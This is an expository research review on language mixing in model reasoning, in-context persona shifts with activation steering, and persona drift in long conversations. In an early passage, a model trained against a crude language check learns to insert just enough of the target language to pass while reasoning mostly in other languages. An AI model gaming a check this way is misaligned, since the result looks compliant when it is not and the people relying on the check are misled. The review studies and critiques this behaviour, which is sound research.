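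In other models, rewarding consistent use of one language has had different effects on accuracy. Mistral reports in *Magistral* (2025) that models in its early training runs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The company translated 10% of its problems into six other languages and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. The model then rarely switched languages and reasoned as well as before. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a small Llama model trained on Ukrainian mathematics problems. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its reasoning shifted almost entirely from Ukrainian to English, and its accuracy rose sharply. Adding a consistency reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but made the accuracy gain noticeably smaller.

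A crude reward can also train a model to appear to stick to one language when it doesn't. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a method that rewarded a model for passing a yes-or-no language check and for the quality of its reasoning, as judged by a stronger model. The model's reasoning was often full of Chinese and English, with just enough of the target language to pass the check.

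Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model can meet the conditions of the theorem by becoming more certain of its answers while its reasoning stays in the same language. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that language consistency must reduce accuracy.

### When mixing appears in training

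*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* compared models from successive stages of training on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in Chinese and English versions. These are the percentages of Chinese problems on which each model switched language at least once:

| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pre-training | 14.8% |
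| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reward for correct answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reward for correct answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward for correct answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Correct answers, language and preferences | 27.1% |

The researchers concluded that mixing appears mainly when training rewards correct answers. The Qwen models fit this well, but R1-Zero mixed less than R1, even though only R1 was rewarded for keeping to one language. The researchers suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely token, and they acknowledge that the models also differ in other parts of their training. Almost all switching was from Chinese to English, and QwQ-32B-Preview switched on only 0.6% of the English problems.

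They also tested checkpoints from a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on English problems. The share of mixed responses rose from 25% before training to 100% by step 1,800. At first, mixed responses scored higher than monolingual ones (0.438 against 0.281), so we'd expect training to reinforce them. At step 1,200, monolingual responses scored higher (0.611 against 0.555), yet mixing kept increasing. That result may be a fluke, since only 14% of the responses at that checkpoint were monolingual. If it isn't, something other than better answers was making mixing more common.

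### What it costs to force one language

The same study blocked every English word while QwQ-32B-Preview solved the Chinese version of MATH500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91%. But on 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. The researchers think its Chinese was stronger than its English on these questions, although it still switched to English when unrestricted.

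The 5.6-point difference may overstate the value of mixing. Blocking English also interrupts the model wherever an English word would naturally come next, which could lower accuracy even if switching languages didn't help. Wang and colleagues used a similar method on logic puzzles, with models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They found that accuracy on English, French and Chinese puzzles fell only slightly when the models had to reason in the script of the question.

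On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did worst when restricted to reasoning in the puzzle's own script. Restricting them to the Latin alphabet instead raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%, depending on the model. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script worked no better than allowing just one. The benefit on these puzzles therefore came from reasoning in a language the model handles well, rather than from mixing languages.

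More training in the weaker language can reduce the loss in performance from reasoning in it. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on problems in 11 languages. Correct answers earned a bonus for reasoning in English in some runs and in the language of the problem in others. On the languages used in training, the models rewarded for English did better by only 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Both versions rewarded reasoning in a single language, so the experiment cannot show whether free mixing would have done better.

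Some evidence suggests that mixing languages can itself improve reasoning. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason in English while leaving names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most comparisons, these models did better than models trained to reason only in English or only in Korean. But the researchers designed this mixture, so the result doesn't show that a model's own language switches help.

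### Telling a choice from a failure

Calling a model's language switch a choice can mean that the switch improves the answer, that it happens where someone could have predicted it would help, and that the model can keep to one language when told to. None of this requires anything in the model to deliberate. Bilingual friends who switch freely can keep to one language when asked, unlike the Italian engineer who kept returning to Friulian.

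*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* provides most of the evidence on whether individual switches help. It compares full solutions with and without a switch at a given point, including some forced switches. Of the 2,144 cases in the MATH500 test set, 241 switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, 204 did the reverse, and 1,699 made no difference. Since helpful and harmful switches were nearly balanced, many may have acted as random disturbances. Changing any word early in a long solution can change the steps that follow, sometimes for the better. A useful control would be to replace the word with a synonym in the same language and count how often the answer changes.

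In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models in 18 languages. When a model switched languages, its answer was more likely to be correct if the words in the other language had the right meaning, and less likely if the switch read smoothly. In a second set of more than 80,000 traces, from models with further training, answers were more often wrong when the model switched frequently. These are correlations, though the analysis of the first set controlled for differences between models, languages and questions. The models often translated the question into a better-resourced language or quoted it in the original. Lin and Jurgens compare this with people who switch to a stronger language to make up for a weaker one, as some patients with aphasia seem to do.

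Language switches are fairly predictable. Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder puzzles and in scientific subjects, and less when the question was in English or Chinese. When a 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, its middle layers decoded mostly into Latin script, and the share of Latin script rose with difficulty in both those layers and the written reasoning. So the other language was active inside the model before it appeared in the text. In QwQ-32B-Preview, many switches were to English technical terms or stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Others were complete changes of language when the model got stuck, and these often did not fix the solution.

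But predictable switches can still be errors. When bilinguals read mixed-language paragraphs aloud, they said some words in the wrong language by mistake, usually where the text changed language. Showing that a model's switches are a useful choice requires predicting which ones will help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* tried to do this with a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations and classifies a possible switch as helpful, neutral or harmful. The program then blocked switches the probe classified as harmful and forced those it classified as helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the entrance examination questions.

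These gains are tiny. Each test set contained a fifth of the problems, about 100 from MATH500 and 24 from the examination, so the improvements amount to fewer than two questions on MATH500 and less than one on the examination. Averaging over five random divisions of the problems makes the results more reliable, but the probe also did poorly on the examination when the researchers scored it directly. They added a point for each good intervention and subtracted one for each bad one, and the average was almost zero (0.00014 per switch point), compared with 0.0056 on MATH500. The study's conclusion that mixing is a deliberate strategy therefore goes well beyond its evidence. If the probe does outperform the model's own switching, that would also show that the model was switching in some of the wrong places.

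### Can the model stop?

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, told models which language to reason in. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs complied 46% of the time. Even when given a problem in French and told to think in French, it reasoned in English about 97% of the time, so a misleading context can't explain those failures.

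The model could write in the requested languages, though. When the researchers started its reasoning with a sentence in the right language saying it would think in that language, compliance on the hard problems rose to 98% and accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On easier school problems, the model already complied 94% of the time, and the opening sentence slightly improved its accuracy. Switching to English therefore helped the model solve the hard problems. It was also predictable, but by the criteria above it was not under control, because an ordinary instruction could not prevent it.

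The full DeepSeek-R1 may do better. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions with instructions about how to reason, such as using only one language, writing in capitals or avoiding commas. R1 followed every language instruction, although Qi and colleagues report that it too failed to think in French on their problems. *ReasonIF* used seven target languages, including English and Chinese, so few of its prompts can have tested French. It left out closed models, such as Claude and OpenAI's o-series, because their developers did not release the full reasoning. Most evidence on mixing comes from open models for the same reason.

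Models' failure to stop mixing languages may have little to do with language. Across all of Kwon and colleagues' instructions, the models followed those about the final response 57.3% of the time and those about the reasoning only 15.6% of the time. None reasoned entirely in capitals when told to. Training that rewards only the answer does little to make a model follow instructions in the steps before it. A model that ignores a request to think in French may have learned not to apply instructions to its reasoning at all, in which case a fix aimed at language selection would not address the cause.

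## Models that change persona after enough examples

A chat model normally answers personality questions as a polite assistant. If its prompt contains enough questions answered by a very different character, it starts to answer as that character, even without being told to. The change can look abrupt, since the model may still answer as the Assistant after a few dozen examples but as the other character after a hundred.

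A model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explained this as a by-product of pre-training, in which a model learns to infer the topic or author of a document. The model infers what a list of examples has in common in the same way. If a persona is one of the things a model infers, then examples should shift the distribution over characters in the persona selection model by an amount we can calculate.

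### Bayes' rule as a running total

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Let *c* be the new persona, *c*′ any other way of behaving, and *x* the examples in the prompt. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how likely the persona was before any examples. The second is the ratio of the examples' probabilities under the two hypotheses. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 8, and each answer in the prompt is twice as likely to come from the new persona as from the Assistant. One answer raises the odds to 2 to 8, a second raises them to 4 to 8, and a third makes them even.

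Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence adds to a running total. To turn the log odds *L* back into a probability, we use:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −4 to about 2%, and 4 to about 98%.

### A formula for belief in a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used this rule to predict when a model will change persona. Their formula, first published in November 2025, is:

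$$\text{log odds} = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the steering strength. The other four symbols are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model and persona.

The constant *b* is the log of the prior odds, which is negative for a persona the model rarely adopts. The last term is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, α would be 0 and the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. Earlier studies had found that each further example helps a model less than the one before, so the formula includes α to allow for slower growth.

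The term *a*·*m* is the effect of steering. The researchers assumed that the log odds of the persona are a weighted sum of the activations. Adding a multiple of the persona's direction to the activations then adds a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever examples the prompt contains, so steering works like a change in the prior.

As an example with invented constants, let *b* = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are −4 + 0.5√*N*. After 16 examples they are −4 + 2 = −2, which makes the persona 12% likely. The table also shows steering that adds or subtracts 1:

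| Examples | No steering | Steering worth +1 | Steering worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 12% | 27% | 5% |
| 36 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 64 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 73% | 88% | 50% |

The crossover, where the new persona becomes as likely as the alternative, is the value of *N* at which the log odds equal 0:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a \cdot m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

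Without steering, the persona change comes after (4 / 0.5)² = 64 examples. Steering worth +1 lowers this number to 36, and steering worth −1 raises it to 100.

### Why the change looks sudden

In this case, the evidence builds up smoothly, at a slowing rate. The first 16 examples add 2 to the log odds, and the next 48 add another 2. But the same amount of evidence changes the probability more near the crossover. Raising the log odds from −4 to −3 increases the persona's probability from 2% to 5%, while raising them from −0.5 to 0.5 increases it from 38% to 62%.

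The output can change even more abruptly than the probability. If the program always picks the more likely answer, it gives the Assistant's answer after 63 examples and the persona's after 65, although the probability has risen by less than two percentage points. The model has processed the examples in the same way throughout, but someone who saw only the answers might conclude that whatever kept it in character had suddenly failed.

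Steering can be misleading for the same reason. A steering push of +1 raises the persona's probability by only 3 percentage points when the prompt contains no examples, but by 23 points when it contains 64. A developer who tested the push only on short prompts would think it nearly harmless.

### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on five personas. Three had antisocial traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), one was a moral nihilist, and one believed that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The persona would answer yes to half and no to the other half, so a model could not match it by always answering yes.

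Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer and averaged it over 100 random selections of examples. They did this for every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each model and persona.

To test the formula, they repeatedly left out the results for about three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the missing results. For Llama, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones, and the predicted crossovers had a correlation of 0.97. The results for Gemma were about as good, but the correlation for Qwen's crossovers was lower, at 0.91. The formula also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to start matching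 a persona.

This is a good result for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the steering strengths left out of the fitting lay between strengths that were included, and the fitting data covered every number of examples. The researchers showed that the formula can fill gaps in a set of measurements. Predicting from a few short prompts when an untested persona will take over would be much harder, because each persona needs its own constants.

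Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to this with a related formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on artificial data, fitted several curves to the first 5% of the points, and predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve had the lowest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the next best). But when they fitted the curves to full results from seven released models, three non-Bayesian curves did about as well as the Bayesian one. They concluded that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but do not prove it.

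### What a yes-or-no questionnaire leaves out

The formula considers only two possibilities, the persona and everything else. But a model that stops answering as the Assistant could become many different characters, and the same examples might support several of them. Yes-or-no answers also reveal little about a persona. A model might give a narcissist's answers to a questionnaire and still write like the Assistant when asked for a paragraph.

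The formula also works on tasks that don't involve personas. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels switched around, so that it had to learn the new labels from examples. The formula predicted the results with a correlation of 0.96. It seems to describe how examples change a model's behaviour in general, so its success with personas doesn't show that a model represents a character and infers who is speaking.

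Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If a model switched suddenly to the new persona at different points in different runs, such as after 30 examples in one and 90 in another, the average over 100 runs would still rise smoothly. The researchers acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than the raw data, so it may describe a population of runs more accurately than any single conversation.

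The formula predicts the effect of steering only within limits. In Llama, the limit was a steering strength of about 3 for the antisocial personas and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the model's answers approached an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

In ordinary text, the number of examples is also a poor measure of evidence. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked how happy or sad a model rated a story after each sentence, and found that the amount of evidence varied enormously with the text. One remark in a conversation could likewise provide more evidence about the speaker than fifty others.

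### Beliefs in the activations

If a model infers its persona, its activations should contain something that behaves like a probability. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for this by giving Llama-3.1-8B lists of first-person statements, each list from one of three personas, and asking for another statement. They had used separate lists to compute the average activations for each persona, and then expressed the activations for each new prompt as a weighted mixture of those three averages.

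For one persona, the weight rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.60 after 16 and 0.95 after 128. Each figure is an average over only three lists, but most of the increases between measurements were smaller than a full jump in just one list would have produced. This suggests the change was at least partly gradual within a single prompt. In prompts that mixed statements from two personas, the weight closely followed the proportion from each.

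They also repeated the yes-or-no format of the earlier study, with five personas. The weight on the persona correlated with the log odds of its answers at 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. However, both quantities rise as the prompt gets longer, and any two rising curves tend to be correlated. The experiment also can't measure the model's prior, because with no statements the prompts for all the personas are identical, and the method gives each persona the same weight.

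Yan and colleagues tested whether changing the activations changed the answers only in small models, not in Llama or Qwen. They had trained the small models on artificial sequences, such as rolls of loaded dice, for which they could calculate the exact Bayesian probabilities. The weights in the activations closely followed those probabilities, and overwriting the weights moved the models' predictions towards the values that the new weights implied. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) could also read such probabilities from the activations of six large open models when the prompts contained artificial sequences.

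There is some evidence that models start these inferences from the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to text written in the voice of another role. With an ordinary prompt, the probability was low at first and rose as the model read more of the text. With a prompt that assigned the role, it was fairly high from the start. The paper's speculative explanation is that the model begins with the Assistant as its main hypothesis and moves away from it as it reads.

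### Departures from Bayes' rule

Coin flips are a simpler test because everyone can agree on the right answer. If we know nothing about a coin and see *h* heads in *t* flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*) chance of heads. After three heads in four flips, this is 4/6, or 67%. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 100 flips. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, and larger models' often became far too confident.

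In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) blamed such errors mainly on poor priors and thought the updating was broadly sound. But a poor prior should matter less as evidence grows, so it is hard to see how it would explain overconfidence after many flips.

If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule weights them all equally, but the formula for personas gives later examples less weight. Setting α to 0 would remove this discount and, in the worked example, move the crossover from 64 examples to 8. Some discount is reasonable because many statements in a personality questionnaire repeat each other, but the researchers chose α to fit the results and did not measure the overlap.

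Models depart more seriously from Bayesian reasoning when they continue text they generated themselves. A Bayesian reasoner learns nothing new from samples of its own predictions, so on average those predictions should stay the same. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that GPT models mostly met this condition when continuing short sequences of coin flips but clearly violated it in longer ones. In a conversation, a model's replies become part of the context for its next reply. If the same fault affects personas, a model's own replies could change its persona without any new evidence from the user.

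The Bayesian description can still be useful. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it can help us understand a system that only roughly follows Bayes' rule, partly because where the system departs from the rule is informative.

### Could competition produce the same jump?

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) explains sudden changes in output without referring to belief. It represents good answers by a vector *B* and bad ones by a vector *D*, each the average of the activations for several typical phrases. At each step, a simplified version of the model combines the vectors of everything in the conversation into a weighted average. It then produces the kind of answer whose vector has the larger dot product with that average.

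As good answers accumulate, the average moves towards *B*, which normally favours more good answers. But if *B*·*D* is greater than *B*·*B*, each good answer adds more support for a bad answer than for another good one, and after enough good answers the output changes. The inference account predicts the opposite, because a run of good answers is evidence that the speaker gives good answers. *B*·*D* can exceed *B*·*B* only if *D* is longer than *B*. Long token vectors similarly gave Chinese characters an undue advantage in Qwen3-8B.

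The evidence for this explanation is thin. The experiment covered only 18 combinations of model and prompt, and no model had more than 410 million parameters. Two cases were borderline, and the formula correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the other 16. But always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13 of the 18. Because most of the changes were immediate, the experiment hardly tested the more interesting prediction, that a long run of good answers can bring on a bad one.

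### What sets the prior

Calling steering a change of prior is also an interpretation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analysed a simplified language model and showed that steering multiplies the probability of each token by an exponential factor. The log odds between any two answers therefore shift in proportion to the steering strength, as in the formula for personas. This result follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities, and it would hold even if the model had no beliefs about who was speaking.

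The constant *b* is equally ambiguous. In the worked example it is −4, perhaps because the persona was rare in the training text. Alternatively, the persona might have log odds of −1 on its own, with a control system subtracting another 3. Both models would give the same answers after any number of examples, with a crossover at 64, so a good Bayesian fit doesn't rule out suppression. If researchers could switch off the control system in the second model, its crossover would fall to (1 / 0.5)² = 4 examples.

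Suppression of the kind in Green's model of bilingual speech would have a different effect, because it grows with the activity of what it suppresses. If a control system cancelled half of the evidence for the persona as it came in, γ would halve and the crossover would move from 64 examples to 256. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without post-training, and their fits suggest that post-training made unwanted personas less likely at the start but did not stop examples from bringing them back. If so, post-training works more like a fixed penalty than like suppression that grows with the persona's activity. But they compared only one pair of models, and the conclusion depends on a Bayesian curve that fitted no better than the non-Bayesian alternatives.

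To find out what sets the prior, researchers have to look at what training changed inside the model. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) did this for DPO, a training method that makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. An earlier study had claimed that DPO works mainly by damping a small set of neurons that promote toxic text. When the researchers gave only these neurons their post-training activations, this produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest must come from changes elsewhere, which could suppress toxic text or support non-toxic alternatives.

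Researchers could run a similar experiment on personas by undoing one change at a time and measuring how far the crossover moves. Removing either extra support for the Assistant or suppression of the competing persona would make the crossover happen after fewer examples, so they would also have to check which of the two each change affects.

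## Assistants that drift from their persona in long conversations

Ordinary conversation can change a model's persona, just as filling its prompt with a hundred questionnaire answers can. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose encountered what GeekWire called the chatbot's "split personality", and it unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep.

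Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from the same week, gave two reasons why the chatbot's tone could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per session and cleared the context after each session. The limit doesn't show which cause mattered more, because a short conversation contains both less text to confuse the model and less of the user's tone to copy.

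Later research on persona drift, in which a model moves away from its intended persona during a conversation, has pursued similar explanations. The instructions that set the persona may lose influence as the text grows, or the conversation may pull the model towards another persona.

### Do instructions fade?

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as conversations went on. Across 200 conversations, they had two copies of the model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as to reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the last message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer it. A short program scored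 each answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

The model also began to follow the other copy's prompt, so in a pairing like this one the French speaker would become more joyful as well as speak less French. Fading alone does not explain this, because a model that only lost its own instruction should return to the default Assistant rather than take on its partner's instruction. The researchers also tested a simulated user with no system prompt, and concluded that the user's prompt had not caused the model to lose its own. But even a user with no instructions presumably wrote in English, which is some evidence that the reply should be in English too.

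Li and colleagues looked for a cause in attention, the operation by which each layer draws on earlier tokens. For every new token, an attention head computes a weight for each token so far. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' activations. The share of attention that goes to the system prompt is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would get this share:

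$$\pi(t) = \frac{P}{P + t}$$

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 100-token system prompt would get half of it after 100 more tokens and a tenth after 900. The researchers measured the prompt's share of attention in one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, a pattern that doesn't match simple dilution. They suggested that the user's messages cause the drops because they differ more from the system prompt than the model's own text does.

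They acknowledged that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. To test whether one causes the other, they increased the attention paid to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share to a power *k* between 0 and 1 and scales down the other weights so that the total is still one:

$$\pi'(t) = \pi(t)^k$$

With *k* = 0.5, a 10% share of attention becomes about 32%. The model followed its prompt better, but its score on a general-knowledge test fell as the intervention got stronger. For the same drop in score, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system prompt before users' messages. It worked better early in the conversation, while repetition worked better later. More attention to the prompt can therefore counteract drift, but this doesn't show that lost attention causes drift, because strengthening the instruction would probably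 help whatever the cause.

### What remains of a prompt

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured fading more directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text. Any remaining difference in the activations must then come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of small trained models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to:

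$$t^{-\alpha}, \quad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens would be about a quarter of what it was after 100. Forgetting was slower in untrained networks with the same design, so training speeds it up.

Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Trained models often give a lot of attention to the first token even when it carries no useful information. Extra attention to the instruction did make models follow it better, but also made them repeat its wording.

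The experiment used text written by people, so it leaves out the effect of the model's own replies. In a real conversation, these replies can preserve the mode after the prompt's influence has faded, since ten earlier answers in French make another one likely. If fading were the only cause of drift, we would still have to explain why the model's earlier replies did not keep it in character.

### Comparison with goal maintenance

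In a bilingual speaker, the nearest equivalent of a system prompt is the goal of speaking a certain language. The speaker has to keep this goal in mind from one sentence to the next, a process called goal maintenance, whereas a model can re-read its instruction, which normally stays in the context word for word. In controlled experiments on small models, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that the model mostly does re-read its goal from the task description when it selects the next step. Very large models may depend less on re-reading. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly contrasts people, whose control processes protect a long-term aim from distraction, with models, which reconstruct their objectives from the latest prompt.

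A model can still give an instruction too little weight. *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, a 2026 paper by Patel and colleagues, argues that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can't increase their focus on a task as distractions build up. This would be a failure of control much like that of the patients who could not keep to one language.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that three models followed a formatting rule 2% to 21% less often when they also had a problem to solve. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a response and hardly at all for rules against doing something. If the extra work had weakened a system that suppresses unwanted responses, we would expect prohibitions to be among the first rules to fail.

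Another test separated the effects of weak attention from those of interference. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) gave 15 models the task of recognising whether an item matched one from a few steps earlier. Sharpening the models' attention barely helped, but removing interference from similar items reduced false alarms from roughly 20–30% to about 10%. A simple classifier applied to the activations also told true matches from misleading ones much better than the models' answers did, so the activations contained the necessary information but the models did not use it properly. If the same is true of personas, a model could drift while its activations still represented the intended persona, and more attention to the system prompt would not solve the problem.

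### Repeating the persona

If drift came only from fading, putting the full persona description next to the latest message should restore the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

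Without correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages. The researchers compared three corrections, showing each to the model for one reply and then removing it. The first was the full description of the persona, the second was a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and the third was specific advice from a separate model that compared the student's current behaviour with its behaviour at the start.

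| Correction | First rating | Last rating | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific advice, when the rating had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Giving the reminder or the description only when the rating had changed worked about as well as a fixed schedule.

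The full description stopped the decline for a while. With the fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals that included the description and fell by an average of 5.19 over the others. This pattern fits inference from context, since the effect disappeared along with the evidence. But the description did not restore the student's rating to its original level, even though it came right before a reply. This may be partly because each rating covered two of the student's replies, only one of which came just after the description.

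Leins and colleagues suggest that models may also fail to apply a description they still have. The success of the specific advice fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because the advice used the same list of symptoms as the ratings, and the model may have learned to satisfy the questionnaire. The friend was also a calm and attentive listener, and the student may have taken on some of that manner. Someone talking about a single school day may also run out of symptoms to mention.

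Drift doesn't always keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the next-token probabilities of three open models differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard for staying on task. The difference levelled off within the short conversations they tested, and reminders lowered it. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

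$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$$

Here *D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the difference at turn *t*. If *b* is negative, values above the balance point −*a*/*b* tend to fall and values below it tend to rise. For Llama-3.1-8B, this point was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force. However, random variation around a fixed average also produces a negative slope, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. The levelling off is better evidence than the slope, and it counts against the idea that control steadily weakens.

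### Measuring distance from the Assistant

The fading explanation fits a persona assigned by a system prompt better than it fits the Assistant, because post-training builds the Assistant into the model's parameters. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026, later at ICML), Christina Lu and four colleagues studied how the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B leave the Assistant persona.

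The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get a list of numbers for each role, called its role vector. They did the same for responses in which the model behaved normally.

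Next they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. The direction with the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the evaluators' end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main directions.

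The researchers defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction, which gave a direction close to the one from the analysis:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first term is the average of the activations for the normal responses, and the second is the average of the role vectors for which the model fully played the role. A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto *v*, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A high value means the model is acting much like its default Assistant.

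Steering experiments suggest that the axis affects behaviour as well as measuring it. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose.

### An axis that predates the Assistant

Something very similar to the axis exists in base models, which have had only pre-training. This suggests that the axis is not part of a mechanism that post-training built to hold the Assistant in place. When Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's responses through its base version, they found almost the same main directions. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both versions processed the same text, and that text already contains the differences between a ghost's answers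 and a consultant's.

Steering the base models provides better evidence. When base versions of Gemma and Llama continued the opening "My job is to", steering them towards the Assistant made them describe supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious or spiritual purposes less often. The axis apparently begins as a contrast between kinds of people in the training text, and post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

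*Many Are My Names* (2026) raises further doubts about how specific the axis is. It used a similar direction to measure the difference between the Assistant and role-play, but did not treat it as the definitive Assistant direction. Some of the features that moved a model along this direction were almost inactive when the model was acting as the Assistant. The study suggests that models may use some of the same mechanisms to distinguish the Assistant from a role and from a story. A low position on the axis may therefore partly reflect a literary writing style.

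### Drift depends on the topic

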